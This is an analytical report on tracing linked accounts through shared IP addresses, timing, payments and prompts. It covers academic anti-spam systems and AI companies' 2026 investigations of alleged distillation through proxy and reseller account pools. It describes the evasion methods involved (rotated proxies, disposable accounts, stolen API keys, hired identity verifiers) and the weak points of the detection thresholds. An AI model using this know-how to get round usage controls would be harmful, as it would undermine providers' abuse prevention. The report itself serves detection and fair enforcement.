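The same result about random graphs can also help find real groups. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) applied it to Microsoft's Hotmail, where spammers were opening email accounts in bulk and using them through botnets. On an average day, there were about 50 of these accounts per infected computer, so many accounts had to share a machine. Infected machines also kept dropping out, so spammers had to move accounts to other machines. Zhao and colleagues therefore expected the same spammer's accounts to share machines repeatedly in different places, and ordinary users' accounts to do so rarely.

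One analysis linked two accounts only if they had shared addresses in at least two autonomous systems (ASes). Several shared addresses in one AS counted once, because providers reassign addresses. This rule removed nearly all the potential links, since almost a thousand times as many pairs had shared addresses in one AS as in two.

No single threshold for the number of shared networks suited every spammer, so Zhao and colleagues raised it step by step, splitting components until each had fewer than 100 accounts. They then discarded any group in which fewer than 80% of the accounts sent more than three emails a day. They needed this extra evidence because the accounts of people who travel with phones can also share several networks.

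In logs from June 2007 and January 2008, which covered over 500 million users, the graph found 11.3 million accounts. A separate test for sudden bursts of sign-ups at one address found 21.2 million, and the two methods together found more than 26 million. Among known spammers who had logged in from at least two ASes, the graph identified 77% in the first month and 86% in the second.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.44% of the accounts they caught were innocent. They had no list of true owners, so they checked whether each username fitted its group's pattern, such as a fixed number of random letters and digits, and counted the exceptions as possible errors. A second estimate, based on accounts older than the attack, gave 0.13%. Both figures concern whether an account belonged to a spammer, not whether all the accounts in a group had the same owner. Zhao and colleagues warn that spammers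 sometimes shared accounts or infected machines, which could put several spammers in one component.

Requiring accounts to share two networks would protect fewer honest customers of an AI API. A web agency's staff may manage clients' accounts from the office and run their programs in a cloud, so the accounts appear together in two ASes every day. Two unrelated customers of a large proxy pool may also use several of the same exit nodes, usually in different ASes.

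*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) is meant to work on any online service, because it needs only the account, IP address and time of each event, not what the account did. The line joining two accounts is weighted by the number of addresses they shared in a day. The paper replaces connected components with the Louvain method, which looks for groups with more lines inside them than chance would produce. Applied to the six accounts, the Louvain method would separate the two homes even if the line between C and D had the same weight as the others.

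Addresses shared by many customers can still cause errors in this kind of clustering. A hundred customers behind one CGNAT address are all linked to one another, so they look like a close-knit group. Stringhini and colleagues reduced the problem by including only accounts that had used many addresses in one day. They tested several minimum address counts on a day's email from 21.4 million accounts at a large webmail provider.

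| Minimum addresses per account | Accounts grouped | Possibly innocent accounts | Groups | Possibly innocent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 9.1% | 3,133 | 42% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 3.0% | 1,291 | 45% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 1.7% | 116 | 41% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0% | 6 | 0% |

The researchers chose a minimum of ten, although the method then found only about 10% of the accounts already known to send a lot of spam. Over five months, it grouped 1.2 million accounts, of which 1.9% were possibly innocent. In the one-day test, flagging every account with ten or more addresses, without grouping, would have been wrong 32% of the time.

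The 1.7% and 1.9% error rates may be too low because Stringhini and colleagues counted a group as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers. The other 90% could include innocent people without affecting the error rate. During the five months, 59% of the accounts in the groups had sent at least one email marked as spam on the day the method caught them. The researchers also inspected 100 random groups and found signs of automation in all of them, which supports their result but does not establish whether every account was malicious.

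The error rate for groups is far higher than for accounts because the wrong groups were small. They averaged about nine accounts, compared with 370 or more for the malicious groups. The researchers suspected that many of the wrong groups came from computers behind a NAT whose public address kept changing. They also expected false groups among users of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share exit addresses. They suggest setting a minimum group size, but an AI company may care about an actor with only nine accounts. The published results give little reason to trust groups of that size.

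Stringhini and colleagues checked the groups by comparing the number of user agents with the number of addresses in each. The numbers are similar for an ordinary person, whose home and office computers each have their own browser. A botnet, however, may run the same program at thousands of addresses. They also looked for the nightly drop in activity that human users produce. Neither check works well for API calls, since an honest company may run one program on a hundred cloud machines all night.

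### Acting at the same time

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that ran at Facebook and Instagram and gave timing a larger role. It matched two actions if they involved the same object and happened within a set time of each other. For logins and photo uploads, the object was the IP address. For follows, likes and app installations, it was the page, app or person that the accounts were promoting, so accounts could still be matched if their IP addresses changed.

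The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of all their distinct actions:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two accounts each log in ten times from one address and eight of the logins coincide, the similarity is 8 matching logins divided by 12 distinct ones, or 0.67. SynchroTrap removes pairs below a threshold and groups the accounts in the remaining pairs into connected components. Facebook kept the thresholds secret.

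Login times make a crowded address more useful as evidence. Most addresses had fewer than 100 Facebook users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Two strangers at such a crowded address will often log in within the same hour on a given day, but they are unlikely to do so day after day. Colleagues who all start work at nine are harder to distinguish from accounts under common control. Facebook discarded groups with fewer than 200 accounts, which would have excluded most offices.

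In August 2013, SynchroTrap found over two million accounts in 1,156 groups. For logins alone, it found 564,000 accounts in 321 groups. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed 99% to 100% of the sampled accounts as malicious, depending on the type of action. The paper does not give the sample sizes. For the three types of action where Cao and colleagues could compare SynchroTrap with Facebook's other systems, those systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts it found.

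This method would work much less well on continuous API traffic. If two busy programs behind one cloud gateway both call a model every minute, nearly all their actions match, even if the programs have different owners. An AI company would learn more from rare events, such as creating a key or signing in to the console, and from moments when several accounts stop or start together.

The person controlling an account may also not be the one who opened it. Among the accounts that promoted apps, Facebook attributed 43% to malware, 21% to people tricked into giving up their passwords and only 29% to fake registration. These are all rounded multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been tiny. Stringhini and colleagues found a group of 5,727 social-network accounts that both the real owners and a botnet seemed to be using. An AI company could correctly link a group of accounts with stolen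 keys to one thief, but banning the accounts would punish the victims.

### Grouping accounts at registration

A platform can also look for groups before the accounts are used. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Xiao, Freeman and Hwa, 2015) grouped LinkedIn accounts that had registered from the same IP address on the same date. A classifier then assessed each group as a whole, mainly from the names, email addresses, employers and universities that people had entered. For example, it checked whether all the email addresses followed one pattern of letters and digits, and whether all the names were rare.

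The classifier scored 0.98 on held-out test data, meaning it would rank a random malicious group above a random legitimate one 98% of the time. The score fell to 0.95 on data from outside the original sample. These scores don't measure how many legitimate groups LinkedIn would wrongly flag at a particular threshold. After LinkedIn deployed the classifier, it identified more than 250,000 fake accounts.

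@Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) describes the two stages, clustering and scoring, separately. Separating them helps with crowded addresses, because a shared address only places accounts in a group, and what happens to the group depends on other evidence. The eighty students in the earlier example would still be grouped on the first day of their course, but their different names and payment cards could clear them. However, their university email addresses could count against them if they all followed the same pattern.

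This approach assumes that an actor registers several accounts from one address, which was often untrue of professional sellers in 2013. With Twitter's permission, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). They report that the sellers registered 79% of the accounts from unique IP addresses, and that the ten most common /24 prefixes accounted for 3% of the registration addresses.

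The 79% seems to be the number of different addresses, about 96,000, divided by the number of accounts. If so, between 59% and 79% of the accounts used an address that no other purchased account used. A system that grouped accounts by address and date would have left most of them ungrouped. Twitter may have seen more shared addresses than the researchers did, because the sellers probably registered many accounts that Thomas and colleagues did not buy.

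Other traces of the registration process were more useful. Thomas and colleagues used them to build a classifier that found several million accounts from these sellers, and Twitter disabled 95% of those accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery.

Account sales also complicate ownership. The sign-up address of a purchased account belongs to the seller, but its later traffic comes from the buyer. If an AI company groups accounts by registration alone, it may merge unrelated buyers who used the same seller. Some sellers also keep access. Thomas and colleagues found that sellers or unknown third parties had logged in to 10% of the purchased accounts after the sale.

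### Evidence that outlasts a change of address

Payment details, timing and request patterns can connect accounts after an address changes, and the company can add their weights to the same graph. After the match at the CGNAT address, the odds that C and D had a common owner were 1 to 200. The company then finds that they use the same payment card. If 30% of accounts with a common owner share a card, compared with one in 100,000 unrelated pairs, this match has a likelihood ratio of 30,000. The odds become 150 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The weight of the line between C and D rises from 3.7 to about 8.2, well above the threshold, so all six accounts form one group.

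How strongly a shared payment card suggests that accounts have the same owner depends on who else might use the card. An agency may pay for its clients' accounts with one card, and a parent may pay for the accounts of two adult children. If the children also live together, the shared card and the shared home address are not independent evidence of a single owner.

Timing is most useful as evidence when the pattern is unusual. Everyone who works office hours in one time zone is active at about the same time, but an account that starts within a minute whenever another reaches its usage limit is much harder to explain by chance. The company still has to rule out a shared cause, such as a cloud provider outage, which may move hundreds of unrelated customers to new addresses at the same time.

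Request patterns include the wording of prompts, the order of calls and how a program responds to errors. As with addresses, a match is stronger evidence when the pattern is rare. Thousands of customers may copy a prompt from a popular tutorial, but a long private prompt with the same misspelling in two accounts strongly suggests that the same software, or at least the same author, produced both. Request patterns can still link accounts after a program moves to a new network, provided the company is allowed to keep and examine the requests. When several matching features come from a single piece of software, as they often do, the company should count them as one piece of evidence.

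API resellers can make request patterns misleading as evidence of who owns an account. Two accounts owned by one reseller may carry requests from different customers and look unrelated. If a customer buys from two competing resellers, the same prompts can appear in accounts with different owners. The pattern then identifies the person who wrote the requests, while the payment card may identify the reseller.

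### Choosing a response

Customers may keep separate accounts for tests, departments or clients, so a shared owner does not prove misuse. An AI company needs evidence both that one actor controls the accounts and that they were used to break its rules. The more a response would hurt an honest customer, the more certain the company should be of both.

The company should act on a suspicion if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the harm the response would do to an honest customer divided by the harm it would prevent if the suspicion is right. The values of *h* in this table are invented.

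| Response | *h* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the accounts for longer | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Give the group one shared usage limit | 0.25 | 20% |
| Ask for verification | 1 | 50% |
| Ban one account | 50 | about 98% |

The right values depend on the case. A shared limit may do a hobbyist no harm, but it could stop a hospital's software in the middle of the day. Waiting also does more harm if the suspected abuse is dangerous, which lowers *h* for a ban.

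Verification gives an honest customer a chance to correct a mistaken grouping, but passing it is weak evidence that an account is honest. Facebook sent CAPTCHAs or text messages to accounts in the groups that SynchroTrap found. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts, depending on the type of action, were later caught again. Cao and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or the real owners had passed the checks. The sellers that Thomas and colleagues studied relied on CAPTCHA-solving services.

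Checks that cost money can still make bulk registration less attractive. Thomas and colleagues found sellers asking $0.45 to $1.50 for a Facebook account with a verified phone number and about $0.10 for one without, though they could not confirm that these offers were genuine. The program that calls an AI company's API cannot answer a request for documents, so the company has to contact a person and allow time for a reply. Otherwise, verification will have the same effect as a ban.

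Banning a group multiplies the consequences of an error. If each of 50 accounts has a 98% probability of belonging to the actor, a ban on all of them will hit one innocent account on average. But the errors may be correlated. If ten of the accounts joined the group through the same address, and that address is misleading, all ten may belong to a different household. Before a group ban, the company can remove each shared address from the analysis in turn and check whether the group splits. It can then ban the accounts with several independent links and ask the others for verification.

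Facebook also distinguished between an account and its actions. It cancelled an action only if it matched at least one action of every other account in the group, which left in place some actions by the real owners of hijacked accounts. Stringhini and colleagues point out that such owners need a password reset, not a suspension. For an API customer with a stolen key, the equivalent is to revoke the key and leave the account open.

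### Appeals and wrongful suspensions

An appeal can bring in facts that aren't in the logs, such as a contract between an agency and its clients or a lease that shows two flatmates at one address. The reviewer needs to see which links put the account in the group, because she can't check the customer's explanation against a risk score alone. The customer also needs some idea of the reason, although the company may not want to reveal exactly how it detects abuse.

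Successful appeals give only a rough idea of how many suspensions were wrong. If a company suspends 1,000 accounts, 30 customers appeal and 15 get their accounts back, then at least 1.5% of the suspensions were probably mistakes. The true share could be much higher, because some honest customers will have moved to a competitor without appealing.

Others will open a new account to keep their product running. The new account will have the same card, servers and prompts as the suspended one, so the company will correctly conclude that they share an owner. If it treats every new account of a suspended customer as an attempt to evade a ban, it will suspend an honest customer a second time, with stronger evidence of ownership than before. The mistake can also spread to other customers if the company trains its next classifier on the accounts it has suspended, as Cao and colleagues recommend doing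 with SynchroTrap's results. The company therefore has to remove reinstated accounts from the training data and recheck any account it banned because of a link to them.

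## What have AI companies found when they traced accounts through proxies?

Most public evidence about linked API accounts comes from a dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs. The leading American AI companies forbid customers to train competing models this way, and Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies have got around both rules by using proxy services that run thousands of accounts. It investigated its own complaint, and outsiders cannot check most of its findings.

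### The February 2026 disclosure

In a post on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The post also describes a proxy network that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how many of the network's accounts are among the 24,000.

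Anthropic lists four kinds of evidence: matching IP addresses, request metadata (data that accompanies a prompt), infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. It does not say how much each contributed. IP addresses appear only in this general list, and the descriptions of the three campaigns mostly mention metadata.

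DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to notice, but Anthropic matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff there. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

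The switch to the new model would be weak evidence by itself, since many honest customers try a new model on its release day. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic suggest that the accounts are under common control, but a reseller's accounts could look the same whoever its customers were. Metadata that match a named employee are more useful because they are evidence about the customer behind the accounts. But *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that tech workers and developers are among the ordinary customers of these proxy services, so a few employees' names would not prove that their employer had ordered the campaign.

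### Two sets of figures for Alibaba

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of a larger campaign (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). According to Uren, the letter reported 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) gives very different figures from the letter. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. The account numbers are not comparable either, because the letter's count covers six weeks and the 3,500 were active at the peak.

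The letter's total is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held from the start of May to 5 June, the remaining 128 million exchanges took place in the next eight weeks, at about 2.3 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later attributed exchanges to Alibaba that it had not yet linked to the company in June, or both.

Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of accounts, according to the September report. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts and used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts, apparently in the second pool, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

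The sudden move is good evidence that one customer used both pools, but not that the customer owned either of them. The DeepSeek and Xiaomi requests suggest that a proxy service ran at least the second pool. An investigator who attributed everything in both pools to Alibaba would have blamed it for two other companies' requests.

Anthropic does not explain how it linked the accounts in the first pool, where residential proxies would have made matching addresses weak evidence. It says that Alibaba's system inserted a fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), this shared prompt allowed Anthropic to attribute the traffic to one coordinated effort, but Anthropic does not describe the prompt's role in the investigation. A shared prompt would be strong evidence that the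 accounts used the same software, unless customers of the same proxy service had copied it from one another.

### The other campaigns in the September report

Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in September. For four of them, besides Alibaba, it gave figures for short periods:

| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
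| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Ten days in June | 273 | Over 3 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Not given | Over 12.1 million |

Zhipu's total may include exchanges from accounts other than the 273, which Anthropic mentions only in connection with one part of the campaign.

Moonshot's requests averaged fewer than six per account per day, while Alibaba's averaged about 860 per account at their peak. A limit on each account's usage might have caught Alibaba, though a busy coding program can also make hundreds of calls a day. It would not have caught Moonshot, whose accounts would have looked suspicious only as a group. Moonshot's accounts may have made more requests than this average shows, because the proxy service could also have used them for other customers.

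Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If Anthropic inferred this from IP addresses, it found the locations of the proxy service's exit nodes rather than that of Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

### When the accounts belong to a reseller

Linked accounts may lead an investigator to an API reseller when she is looking for some of its customers. Anthropic found an example while investigating a grant application for virus research. The account behind it had a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. But the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them produced the grant application in about an hour.

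The shared login proxies were evidence about the reseller's operator, but they provided no evidence about the customer who wrote the application. An investigator who treated the account as one person would have attributed a dozen customers' interests to that person. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, so banning the account would still be justified, but the ban would not identify the person whose research caused the concern.

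In Moonshot's case there was another layer. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of Kimi, its own model, to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Each kind of evidence could therefore point to a different party:

| Evidence | Party it would probably identify |
|---|---|
| IP address | The proxy service, or the owner of a connection it used |
| Sign-up and payment details | Whoever opened the accounts |
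| Subject of a request | The Kimi user who wrote it |
| Instructions that Moonshot's software added | Moonshot |

One Kimi user was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. His requests contained code and working passwords, and he had no way of knowing that they went to Anthropic. An analyst who relied only on the text of the requests might have concluded that the state-owned company controlled the account.

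If Anthropic's account is right, the forwarding is stronger evidence against Moonshot than the staff profiles Anthropic cited in February. Only somebody with access to Kimi's traffic could have forwarded Kimi users' requests to Claude. A third-party seller of Kimi access could have done so, but would have had little reason to substitute a model that normally costs more.

The number of accounts a reseller controls is also little evidence of how much of the traffic belongs to any one customer. Suppose a reseller spreads all its customers' requests evenly over 5,000 accounts. An AI lab sends 60% of the requests, and 400 other customers send 0.1% each. An investigator may be certain that the reseller controls all the accounts, but two requests picked at random have only a 36% chance of coming from the same customer (0.6², plus a tiny amount for the small customers). If she attributed all the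 traffic to the lab, she would overstate its use by two-thirds. To work out the lab's share, she would have to sort the requests by customer, rather than the accounts.

Sorting by account works better if the reseller gives each customer separate accounts. Anthropic has described mixing across a whole network and, in the virus case, within one account, but has not said which is more common.

Uren lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the customers of these services, along with smaller resellers who buy access in bulk. Some services also sell records of their customers' conversations with Claude, which AI labs can use for training. Anthropic says SenseTime used such purchased conversations. SenseTime did not send the requests that produced them, so comparing accounts could not have revealed this distillation of Claude.

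MiniMax, by contrast, allegedly owned its reseller through a shell company. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax set up the service to collect its customers' conversations, partly because the service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. The choice of models is weak evidence, since customers in China can already buy Chinese models directly, so an ordinary reseller might also leave them out. The ownership link matters more, but Anthropic does not explain how it found that link.

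Some accounts in a reseller's pool may also have innocent owners. Anthropic says proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. In a separate criminal case, someone used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### One published address

Anthropic published network details about a group of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to impersonate human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, it found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic attributed the apps to a studio in China that obtained and rotated its accounts through Chinese resellers and proxies.

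The studio's API traffic passed through a proxy in the United States at 38.129.138.244, in autonomous system AS26042. Other AI companies can search their logs for this address. Anthropic believes the studio controlled the listed infrastructure. If so, a match from April would be much stronger evidence than a match at a reseller's server. A match from November would be weaker, because another customer may have rented the address by then.

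Anthropic banned both a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Employee accounts can help an investigator connect a pool of disposable accounts to a real firm, though Anthropic does not say it identified the studio this way.

### Attributing accounts to an organisation

Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to a specific organisation, instead of banning the accounts one by one, so that it can act more comprehensively. The move to Alibaba's second pool shows that even a ban on thousands of accounts may only redirect the traffic. If Anthropic knows which organisation is behind the requests, it can look for the same prompts and software in accounts it has not yet linked to that organisation.

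This approach does not keep a determined organisation out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-sciences researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers kept their access through partners that offered zero data retention.

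Attributing activity to an organisation also requires more evidence than grouping accounts. The investigator has to show that one operator controls the accounts, that particular requests came from a particular customer and that this customer acted for the named organisation. If she is 99%, 95% and 90% sure of these steps, each assuming the earlier ones are right, she can be about 85% sure of the whole accusation. IP addresses mainly help with the first step, and a mistake in the last would mean accusing the wrong organisation.

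Identity checks may not show who uses an account either. Anthropic can require verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. But Uren reports that intermediaries recruit people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person. A genuine identity document may therefore belong to someone who has never used the account.

### What other companies and governments have reported

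OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group saw attempts to distil Gemini increase over the preceding year, and that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. These reports suggest that other companies besides Anthropic face this problem, but they give no numbers of accounts to compare with Anthropic's.

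On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the passage. Anthropic had reported 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so the memo may partly repeat what AI companies had told the government.

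In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list includes all of these companies except StepFun, and also has Xiaomi and SenseTime.

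At least one passage in the advisory is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This may be only a careless date, and it does not refute the accusation, but it shows why readers would benefit from seeing the underlying evidence.

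The agencies also recommend looking for signs such as subscriptions in use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs and possible responses. Constant use is more suspicious on a subscription meant for one person than on an API account.

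One recommended response is to move suspected operators to a less capable model without telling them. Mistakes are then harder to correct than with a ban, because a wrongly suspected customer may never learn that there is a decision to appeal.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a security firm, confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. These relays are known in China as "transfer stations". The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. These figures count servers, and one operator may run many.

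About 87% of the first group ran the same freely available program. An AI company that recognised this program behind two accounts would learn that both probably used a relay, but the match would be very weak evidence of a shared operator.

Team Cymru also examined a cluster of 304 relays at a few American hosting providers. The relays received connections from over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, but only 17 of them sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. The other relays may have passed requests through further proxies or served customers of other AI companies. An AI company that receives a list of relay addresses may therefore find few of them in its own logs, even if many of the relays' requests eventually reach it.

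Over the eight days, the 17 relays sent Anthropic about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4 gigabytes. Team Cymru considered this consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the requests and did not claim they were distillation. Coding programs often resend long files and earlier messages with each call, so ordinary programming could also produce far more upload traffic than download traffic.

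### Replies from China and doubts about the evidence

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. The embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline. TechRadar quotes an earlier embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Beijing also rejected the September advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

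Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. His argument is about whether distillation is acceptable and does not address whether Alibaba used the accounts.

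More recent reporting gives some independent support to the claim that the practice is common. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a November 2026 Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A project of that size would not need thousands of accounts, so account tracing may miss much small-scale distillation. The documents do not show who controlled the accounts that Anthropic banned.

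At meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

Neither Anthropic's February post nor the distillation part of its September report includes the addresses used in the distillation campaigns, the links between accounts or an error rate. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no probability or record of how often such judgements have been right. An error rate would be hard to calculate because few operators confess and the true owners of most accounts remain unknown. Anthropic could still publish partial evidence, such as how many banned accounts it later restored or how often its method wrongly links customers whose ownership it already knows.

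Companies may also misjudge what an account is used for. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026), a Russian news report from November, reports that a doctoral student in Hong Kong used Claude to manage an experiment in which an open model generated training data. He says Anthropic ended his sessions and switched him to an older model because it mistook the work for training a competitor. Anthropic had not commented, and nobody has confirmed his story. If it is true, correctly identifying the account's owner would not have prevented the mistake.

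### Sharing addresses between companies

Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other companies and with authorities, and has used other companies' observations to support its own attributions. Team Cymru gave the relay addresses it found to the affected AI companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers, cloud platforms and API intermediaries to compare activity across their services.

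A report from a second company is the strongest evidence when it comes from that company's own logs. Suppose Anthropic sends another AI company a list of addresses, and that company suspends the accounts that used them. If Anthropic then treats the suspensions as confirmation, it counts its own evidence twice. The companies can avoid this by recording where each suspicion came from and by not sharing some findings until both have finished their analysis.

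Residential addresses often serve as exit nodes only briefly, so a useful entry for one on a shared list would also include the exact time and the type of network.

### When is an IP address personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what companies may share, because it protects information about people who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An AI company that has stored an IP address with an individual customer's name and email can identify that person. It is harder to say whether a company that has only the IP address can do so.

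Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The websites could not identify a visitor from a changing address, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such an address is personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means that are reasonably likely to be used to identify the visitor with the provider's help. This could be the case in Germany, where the operator could ask the authorities to obtain the information after a cyberattack.

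The court also accepted that a website operator might have a legitimate interest in storing addresses to keep its service running. An AI company could make a similar argument about fighting fraud, but it would have to show that it needed the data and that its interest outweighed those of the people affected. The GDPR therefore does not prohibit sharing suspicious addresses, but a company would find it hard to justify sharing its customers' complete connection histories.

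In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU authority for failing banks, had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told those people about Deloitte. The court held that whether coded data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the SRB's duty to inform them depended on what the SRB itself knew when it collected the data, so it could not avoid this duty because Deloitte saw only codes.

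These rulings suggest that the legal status of an AI company's list of IP addresses can depend on who receives it. A research group with no customer records might be unable to identify anyone on the list. Another AI company could match the addresses with its own customers' names, so many entries would probably be personal data for that company. The address of a server that a firm rents may not relate to any individual, while a residential exit address may relate to a household that has nothing to do with the abuse.

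Replacing each IPv4 address with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from it, would give little protection. There are so few possible addresses that a recipient who knows the hash function can calculate the code for every one and look up the originals. A secret key can prevent this, but two companies that want to compare their lists must either share the key or use a more complex method that reveals only the addresses they have in common.
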